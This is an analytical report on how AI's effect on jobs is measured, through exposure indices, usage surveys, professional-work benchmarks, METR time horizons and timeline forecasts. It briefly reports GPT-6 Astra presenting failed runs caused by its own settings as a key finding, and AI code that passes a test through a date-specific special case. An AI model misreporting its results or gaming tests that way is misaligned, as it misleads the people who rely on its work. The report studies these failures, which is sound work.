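An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI's link to dexterity is 0.1 and its link to reasoning is 0.7. A slaughterer's job gives dexterity a weight of 4 and reasoning a weight of 1, so its exposure is (0.4 + 0.7)/5, or 0.22. A surgeon's job gives both a weight of 4, so its exposure is (0.4 + 2.8)/8, or 0.40. The surgeon's job requires as much dexterity as the slaughterer's and more reasoning, yet its exposure score is almost twice as high.

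That makes sense if exposure means that AI might help with part of the job, such as planning an operation, but not as a ranking of which job a machine could take over first. Whether a machine can take over a job depends more on the weakest of its necessary abilities than on their average. A robot that can't hold a scalpel steady can't replace a surgeon, even if it is good at diagnosis.

### What workers use AI for

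By 2026, researchers could compare these predictions with how people used AI at work. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities O*NET lists for their occupation, then asked which they did and which they used AI for.

The exposure scores tested explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.2 to 0.7. The best score is about as good a guide to AI use as researchers could expect from a single number, and the worst is close to useless.

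The broad pattern of AI use fits the predictions. Workers in business, finance and computing use AI most, especially for analysing data and writing, and workers in personal services use it least. The pattern fits the OECD's gap index less well. By that index, AI would have to improve by another level before many computing jobs became highly exposed, yet people in those jobs are already among the heaviest users. This is partly because AI can help a programmer long before it can do everything a programmer does.

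Clerical and administrative workers are the other clear exception. Their jobs have high exposure scores, and the smallest gap of all on the OECD's index, but they use AI less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of them have modest technical skills or face privacy and compliance rules. People with a lot of freedom in how they work tend to use AI more than predicted.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with logs of conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The logs don't depend on people remembering what they used AI for, but they rarely show the user's occupation. A lawyer who polishes a contract and a scientist who polishes a paper both appear to be editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers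 have an occupation that includes that task in O*NET. A study that counts those conversations as evidence about editors will greatly overstate how much AI has changed editors' jobs.

### Whether exposed occupations have shrunk

Evidence on employment is mixed. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee that compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and slightly shorter hours. If that relationship held across the whole range of exposure, an occupation 40 points more exposed than another would have lost 22 to 34 percentage points more of its employment in two years. AI is unlikely to have caused all of that decline, because even after this period fewer than half of workers in most occupations were using it. Other changes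 that affected office and technology jobs in the same years could explain part of the decline.

Young workers may have felt the effects first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The weight such results deserve depends on how well the researchers identified the exposed jobs. Bick and colleagues consider chat logs likely to be an inaccurate proxy for exposure, and they list 2026 work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among the studies that have used them this way.

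In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours about two years after ChatGPT's release. Lund and colleagues point out that this study covers only occupations that match neatly between the American and international classifications. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) reports a marginally positive overall effect on income in the United States. That effect may depend on whether AI supplements workers or does the work for them.

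None of this reliably tests the exposure scores, because employment can rise even when a score is right. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Wealth Professional quotes the economist Jeffrey Roach as observing in May 2026 that diagnostic imaging centres were hiring to meet extra demand, while demand for bookkeeping had fallen. AI can speed up both kinds of work, so the difference apparently came from whether customers wanted more of the service.

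### Wrong about AI, or early about its use?

When people don't use AI for a task with a high exposure score, either the score overstates what AI can do or people have been slow to adopt it. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts, because AI may remain unable to do the task for years, while slow adoption can end within one or two.

Differences among workers who do the same task help to distinguish the effect of AI's abilities from that of gradual adoption. Bick and colleagues found that no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and most rates were much lower. If 40% of the people who do a task use AI for it, AI is evidently of some use there, and its abilities can't fully explain why the other 60% don't use it. Their jobs may differ in ways that the task description misses. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises most exposure indices for treating everyone in an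 occupation as doing the same bundle of tasks. But experience with AI seems to matter too, as it would if adoption were gradual. In Bick and colleagues' survey, experienced users used AI for more tasks, and people whose jobs included a task where AI use was common were also more likely to use it for their other tasks.

Clerical work would be a good place to apply this. If clerks who have used AI for a year still do their filing and billing by hand, the scores are probably too high. If they have handed most of it over, the average is low mainly because that change takes time. A German survey by Lindenlaub and colleagues, described by Bick and colleagues, suggests a third possibility, that workers may not use AI for a task because they are still better at it or because using AI costs too much. Clerks could then have good reason not to use AI even for work it can do, as the exposure score indicates.

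Old scores add an error in the other direction. Many policy studies still use the 2023 ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues based on what GPT-4-era models could do. Lund and colleagues put the improvement since then at 26% on Epoch's capability index, but percentage gains on that index mean little. The gain is about 33 points. Epoch's rule of thumb is that time horizons double with every five points, so this gain would make them roughly 90 times longer.

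A 2023 score may therefore match AI use in 2026 because two errors cancel out. The score underestimates what AI can now do, but workers use only part of that capability. A forecaster who took the match as proof that the score was accurate would underestimate AI use once adoption began to catch up.

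## Testing AI on professional work

Exposure scores are guesses about what AI could do in a job, and surveys of AI use depend partly on how quickly people take up new tools. A more direct check is to give an AI system a professional task and ask people who know the work whether they would accept the result. Several groups have done this since 2025. In February 2026, the best systems matched or beat a human expert's work 74% of the time in one trial and 4% in another.

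### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The higher score comes from GDPval, which OpenAI built around the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives some examples. An account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a possible client from a price list, and a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports on an insurance claim. Experts took about seven hours per task on average.

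Other experts then compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, which gives the 74%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an AI exactly as good as the human experts would win or tie 57% of the time, assuming 14% ties and an even split of the rest. A win also doesn't mean the work was good enough to use, since the human version may have been poor too.

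The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 projects that freelancers had already sold on Upwork. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client $600.

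When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to Tech Brew (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4% in February 2026, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best score was still below 5% by mid-2026. Out of 240 projects, those scores amount to six successes, about ten, and fewer than 12. These scores and the GDPval scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better on both tests.

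A reader commenting on the October post by Hong and colleagues broke down the failures on the index. In 45.6% of them, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 35.7% the files were incomplete or malformed. A better model might fix an unfinished file fairly easily, but fixing an ugly animation probably takes better visual judgment.

### Why the two trials disagree

A third trial, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, helps explain the gap. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The figures below, from Brand and Burnham, are as of February 2026.

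| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the work | Experts, for the trial | Experts, for the trial, who made it hard for AI | Real clients |
| Typical output | Office documents | Short written answers | Designs, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judged it | Human experts | A language model with a checklist | Human experts |
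| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

If task length were the main cause, APEX-Agents should have the highest score, and it doesn't. Length can't explain much of the gap between the other two either. If success fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does on software tasks, a system that succeeds on 74% of seven-hour tasks would succeed on about 47% of 29-hour tasks. A drop to 4% would require a slope more than three and a half times as steep. The comparison is rough, because different models hold the two records and task lengths vary widely around the averages, but most of the gap must come from something else.

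The most likely explanation for the difference in results is the kind of output each test requires. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, product design and video editing. GDPval is mostly research and writing, and language models are much better with text than with images and sound. Someone who wanted to know whether AI could do an insurance clerk's paperwork would learn more from GDPval, even though its tasks are invented and the Remote Labor Index uses real ones.

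An AI's score also depends on its tools and time limit. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computer that some agents used for the Remote Labor Index, so those agents used weaker substitutes. Other agents passed the video work to a separate model that is bad at showing text, which lowered their scores. In the earliest runs, agents also had only an hour for projects that took people several days. The researchers later extended the limit and installed more software, but this didn't seem to help much, as Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

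Some flaws in GDPval make it easier. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has passed. One task asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web may look up what happened.

All three trials give the AI one set of instructions and grade one submission. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with top scores would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the whole approach of predicting automation with ever more complex benchmarks fundamentally flawed.

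Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report the latest models' scores on a newer benchmark. The 206 tasks, which their firm SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist partners, come from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%.

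These low scores partly reflect how the benchmark was designed and scored, so they don't mean that AI is a fifth of the way to doing the work. SemiAnalysis wanted a hard test that would leave room for future models to improve, and it gives no partial credit on law and finance tasks. Safety filters also stop some models from attempting certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and the benchmark counts each refusal as a failure. This is a fair way to measure how useful a model is to a biologist, but a poor way to measure whether it could have done the task.

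### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by testing models on work that its own staff do regularly and holding that work to the same standard as its staff's. In Hong's November 2026 trial, none of the six models, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met that standard.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about the same background information as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

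Each task had a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right. The leading models met 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% average doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be meeting the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

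A model that meets 65% of the items in a task is still far from producing acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten items and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per item, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 85% it succeeds 20% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real items aren't independent, and models probably improve last on the hardest ones. Still, a model could improve steadily for a year while completing almost no tasks, and then start to complete many within a few months.

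In one failure, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. An employee might make that mistake, but would probably notice that so many blanks were odd. Astra reported them as a key finding about what the models could do. In another failure, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart. An Epoch designer given the same job made a clean, simple one.

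The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions specify most of what a good result requires. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with these tasks.

Epoch removed a basic charting task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks hides progress, because if a trial drops every task AI learns to do, its results will show AI failing every remaining task until none are left. In an earlier attempt in February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he gave it from his own job, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

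Epoch's standard is also demanding. New employees rarely have to get everything right in one attempt without asking a question, and many would probably fail if they had to. The trial tests whether Epoch could stop checking the AI's work, which is a sensible test for an employer but a harder one than whether the AI is useful. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also too few to show much about other offices.

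### METR's judgment tasks

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR looked for the same weakness in AI research. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks whose answers no program can mark. In one, a model designs a new test of AI abilities, and METR researchers score the design. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's.

The models fell short of people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America. The material may be the same set of already rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring arguments is a reasonable test of judgment because the AI's scores can be compared with human ratings, even though no calculation gives the right answer. But the comparison is only as good as those ratings, and philosophers disagree a great deal.

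The results for designing tests are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR employees didn't consider a single AI-designed test useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These can both be true if a test can meet the bar without being useful. Models may therefore have improved at designing tests, but the higher rating doesn't show that a researcher could now leave the job to them.

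When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information to put first. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions.

By the autumn, models had improved a lot at work that is easy to check. METR (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off, but it is unlikely to have asked for this conclusion if it wanted to make its model look good.

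Researchers may not be able to plot a trend in AI judgment for some time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify. People have to read and score every answer, so researchers can test far fewer tasks, and a scale from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no units.

### When the tests pass and the reviewer says no

Software seems to be the only profession whose work a computer can check, but automatic tests check only part of it. A March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that projects would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes.

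Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February 2024. An AI adds a line that treats that one date as a special case, the test for that date passes, and the benchmark records a success. A maintainer would send the change back, because the program will crash again in 2028. Maintainers also reject working code that nobody else can follow or that repeats something the project already has, because they have to maintain it afterwards.

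Counting only work that reviewers accept can greatly shorten a time horizon. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If reviewers accepted two-thirds of the work that passed the tests, at every task length, GPT-5 would need to pass the tests 75% of the time for half its work to be acceptable. Its curve reaches 75% at about 36 minutes, so the horizon would shrink by nearly three-quarters. If reviewers accepted only half of the passing work, GPT-5 would need to pass the tests every time. Its curve doesn't reach 100% at any task length, so it would have no 50% horizon.

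Some rejections depend on who reviews the code. When METR's contractors scored code changes for the original time-horizon study, their scores agreed only moderately. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people. The fairest measure would be how much more often they reject an AI's changes than those of a competent programmer they don't know, when both pass the tests.

### Developers working with AI

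Companies that use AI mostly have an employee work with it, correct it and take over when it gets stuck, and few hand it a whole project. METR has studied this kind of collaboration with randomised trials, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI for a given task.

The best-known result, which surprised many people, is that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19% in early 2025, so a one-hour job took about 71 minutes. The developers knew their code well, which may explain the slowdown. The same kind of familiarity had made maintainers much faster than METR's contractors. AI of that period lacked it, so explaining the job to the AI and checking its work could easily take longer than doing the job.

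That result is now out of date. METR reported in early 2026 that newer models seem to speed developers up meaningfully, and that the true gain was probably larger than its data showed. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. With AI, the ten tasks take eight hours, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the study, the remaining seven take six and a half hours with AI and seven without it, so the study would find a saving of only 7%.

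Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time for a single task hard to define. Someone who starts three one-hour jobs together and finishes them all two hours later has saved an hour, but timing each job separately would show that it took two hours instead of one. METR concluded that its trial design had become unreliable.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

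The study had only one task, so nobody could keep the best tasks out of it. Counting people's active time should also help with the problem of agents that work in the background. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Its task was also close to ideal for AI because a timer quickly shows whether each change has worked, so we shouldn't expect the same 1.8 figure for writing a grant application.

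A speed-up on one task also needn't speed up a whole organisation by the same amount. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from early November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Any such company-wide speed-up depends on how much time the company spends on tasks like the one in the pilot and how much it spends deciding what to try next.

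### Differences between the test and the job

The usual explanations for why AI does worse at work than on tests are missing context, unclear goals, the need to work with other people, and slow feedback. The trials support some of these explanations better than others.

Missing context probably explains the 2025 slowdown, but it can't be the main problem everywhere. The Remote Labor Index gives the AI all the information a project needs, and AI still fails nearly every time. At Epoch, the models had about as much background as a new colleague and many examples of good work. APEX-Agents gives models far more files than they need, including papers from unrelated clients, so part of the difficulty is choosing which ones matter. A longer memory or access to the company's files may help less than employers hope.

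Unclear goals come up more often. Fable 5.1 had to decide what to leave out of a chart, Astra had to decide what counted as a finding, and Mythos 5 had to choose its own measures of success, and all three chose badly. The Remote Labor Index is again the exception. A request to arrange a named song for named instruments is quite clear, so failures on the index probably come more from weak skills with sound and images than from unclear goals.

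The trials of AI working alone hardly test how it deals with other people, since none lets it ask the client a question or show a draft. This makes the work easier in one way, because the AI never has to calm an angry client or get figures out of a busy colleague. But it may also make AI look worse than it is, because the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index may have consulted their clients as they worked, while the AI had to work from the brief alone.

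The effect of slow feedback is the hardest to judge, because the trials end when the work is delivered, before anyone could know, for example, whether the earbud animations sold any earbuds. AI does best where feedback is quick, as in the speedrun and METR's pilot, and badly at designing tests, whose value may take months to appear. But tasks with slow feedback usually have unclear goals as well, so we can't tell from these results which of the two causes the poor performance. Asking AI to predict a shop's sales for the next quarter would help to separate them, since the goal is clear but the answer takes three months to arrive. Epoch could test the effect of other people even more easily, by running its tasks twice and letting the models ask the staff questions the second time.

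## How these differences make forecasts uncertain

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length, a success rate and a doubling time, then assumes that progress continues at that pace. METR's original target was a month of work, or 167 working hours, at a 50% success rate. The formula is

date = *d* + *T* · log₂(*L* / *h*)

where *h* is the best horizon on the starting date *d*, *L* is the target length and *T* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target.

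Faisal gives the latest horizon as about a working week and the doubling time as 3.6 months. A month of work is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026, AI would get there in early July 2027. At the older seven-month doubling time, it would get there in February 2028. The original trend implied 2030, according to METR's note on the limits of its method.

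All these dates are for when AI will have a 50% chance of completing well-specified software tasks, with task length measured by how long people new to the project take. Most people who ask when AI will do a month of work probably mean something else.

### Changing the human assumptions

A horizon *c* times shorter than METR's delays the date by log₂(*c*) doubling times. The table applies this to the gaps from earlier sections.

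| Changed assumption | Horizon is shorter by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 98% success | 90 | 6.5 | 23 months | 45 months |
| Replacing someone who knows the project | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 19 to 24 months | 37 to 47 months |
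| All human times overstated by the usual spread between people | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |

Some corrections lengthen horizons instead. Counting the baseliners' failed attempts makes horizons 28 to 47% longer, which moves the forecast date one or two months earlier if horizons grow at the faster pace.

The number of doublings lost at a required success rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *b*, where *b* is the success-duration slope, here 0.6. The 98% row is a guess, and the row for project knowledge is based on only five jobs.

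A hundredfold gap delays automation by only two years at the current pace of progress, and by nearly four years at the slower pace. Mistakes about the human side therefore matter more if progress slows.

Suppose a company wants AI to do a month of on-screen work, succeed 80% of the time and replace someone who already knows the job. Multiplying the three factors gives a gap of 1,000 to 9,000 times, or 10 to 13 doublings. This moves the forecast date to between mid-2030 and mid-2031 at the faster pace, and to between late 2033 and late 2035 at the slower one. Multiplying probably exaggerates the delay, because the gaps may overlap. For example, knowing a project may save a person little time on the part of the job spent clicking through ordinary programs.

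The 80% row may also be too optimistic for recent models. On METR's standard curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, a ratio of about ten instead of five. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, noticed that the two horizons had stopped rising together. The way the curve is fitted seems to be part of the reason. In a March 2026 analysis, METR also fitted a single slope for all models, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell back to about five. That version predicted results on unseen task families better than any other METR tried.

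### Errors that grow with distance

Each correction in the table adds the same delay whether the target horizon is a month or a century, but an error in the doubling time shifts the date more for longer horizons. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months delays the one-month horizon by seven months and the horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) by 19 months, from July 2028 to March 2030.

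The gap between the benchmark and real work also grows if benchmark performance improves faster. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons on some real job double every seven, the gap triples each year. A forecaster who measured a 40-fold gap today and treated it as fixed would be wrong within months. Equal multiples of task length can also represent unequal gains, as Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, so the pace of progress over one part of the scale may not carry over to the next.

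METR defends its trend by noting that a constant error in human times does not change the doubling time. It also argues that even an error that grows with task length would do little harm, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That is about 13.3 doublings. If METR had the times for the shortest tasks right and overstated those for the longest by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be false, and the measured doubling time would be about 8% too short. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times change by less than 10%.

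The defence works well for the long-run trend but much less well for the last year. Nobody was timed completing most of the longest tasks, and those tasks largely determine the newest models' horizons. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If one of last year's doublings came from overstated task lengths, the true doubling time would be 5.1 months and the current horizon 20 hours. AI would then reach a one-month horizon in March 2028, eight months later than in the first calculation.

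Even random errors in task length may have made the latest models look better than they are. METR estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of staff estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest will tend to be those whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The correction hardly affects models before Claude Opus 4.5.

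### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. METR tested this in 2025 on models from 2019 onward and found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Jonas Moss has argued that METR's data can't distinguish between the plausible trajectories. Both can be right, because the data could rule out a hyperbola without ruling out a much gentler curve that would still change a long-range forecast.

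The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months. It shows how many months AI takes to reach three targets if each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Target horizon | Same time | 10% less each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| One working year | 20 | 16 | 26 |
| 100 working years | 44 | 26 | 80 |

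The three curves reach the one-month target within a month of each other. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress either way, so the next few measurements would barely help to tell the curves apart. Yet only the middle curve reaches an infinite horizon, which it does after three years because its shrinking doubling times add up to 36 months.

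There is a reason to expect something like the middle curve eventually. An AI that could do everything people can do would not begin to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Regular doublings never reach infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth in horizons must speed up first. METR's note calls this a good argument.

The argument for an infinite horizon, however, depends on a generous standard of human ability. By METR's own procedure, its human baseliners had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and an equally good AI would have the same. To have an infinite horizon, an AI would need at least a 50% chance of completing tasks of any length that someone, somewhere, could finish. The argument also doesn't establish when the bend in the trend begins, which could be at a horizon of a week or of ten years.

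One milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, much like the 10% in the table. According to METR's note, changing that parameter alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

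METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to this sensitivity and offers a model with eight parameters instead of 33. A forecast with fewer parameters is easier to check, but it still lacks the evidence needed to determine the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project now relies less on horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need.

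### The AI Futures Project's latest forecast

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected a stronger system even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

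Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

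Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the rate of overall progress. Some progress comes from extra computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding new algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

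The match is interesting, but self-reports are weak evidence, and each step of the calculation rests on a rough assumption. Outsiders also can't check the main estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The forecast still depends on comparing AI with people. Lifland and colleagues use several methods, one of which extrapolates "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, along a scale that runs from the median human researcher upward. That method gives July or September 2027, and the others range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Research taste is close to the kind of judgment on which models did worst in METR's public tests, so it is a large assumption that they will climb the human scale steadily. A result that was very unlikely under the group's own model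 is also a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, as well as to move its middle.

### How past forecasts have done

METR's original trend was too slow. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 12 hours by November 2026, but the actual figure was about 40. METR's 2025 paper had also suggested, based on a handful of models, that the pace might have been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts that faster pace at one doubling every three to five months. A four-month doubling time predicts 49 hours, which is closer to the actual figure than the prediction from the carefully measured six-year trend.

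ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025. When no model reached it, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, by METR's central estimate.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and couldn't keep doing so once it made up a sizeable part of their spending. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

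A less accurate guess, in a footnote to the same forecast, was that horizons of about six months would be enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR estimates that research at Anthropic has already sped up by about that much, while public models have horizons of about a week. Companies' internal models are stronger than their public ones, and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. Even so, six months is about 25 times as long as a week, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or nearly 17 months at the current pace of horizon growth. Choosing the wrong target length can therefore distort a forecast as much as a large error in the measured horizon, and in this case it made the predicted date too late.

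Ajeya Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is the easiest to score because she gave a full range. Her median for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. November's figure of about 40 hours is well above her first median but only at the top of her first range. At the current pace, another month adds only about 20%, so her March guess now looks too high, though the error bars are wide enough that 100 hours could still turn out to be right.

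The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades averaged many measures, while the later one used a single measure that outsiders can hardly check. A reader who saw only one of these results could think the scenario was behind schedule or ahead of it, depending on which one they saw.

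### What 2026 did for the critics

Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer, *Against the METR graph*, objects to how people use the chart. According to Transformer, they share screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Results from 2026 support the objection to that inference. In Hong's trial, models with horizons of about a week still failed to meet the standard for an employee, and Kinniment and colleagues found them weaker on tasks that call for judgment. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this weakness was unsurprising and welcomed METR's more creative tests, according to Newsroom America.

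*How to game the METR plot* also criticizes the statistics, arguing that people were drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 samples. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The criticism still holds as a warning about estimates for single models.

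It has proved less sound as a reason to ignore the trend. Time horizons kept growing quickly through 2026 on a new set of tasks, and Epoch's separate index began rising faster too. People who dismissed the chart in 2025 probably expected much less from software agents than they can do now, and those who took it most seriously also tended to underestimate the agents.

One mathematical result strengthens Adam Scholl's objection that time is a poor unit of difficulty. Models with a time horizon of about a week on software tasks have proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991, which nobody could have predicted from that horizon. The flaw in the measure is therefore little reason to expect slow progress. Scholl's doubt about projecting from simple, precisely specified tasks also fits METR's results on open-ended work, though METR has too little data yet to say how fast models are improving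 there.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the AI usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR (2026) warned in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes.

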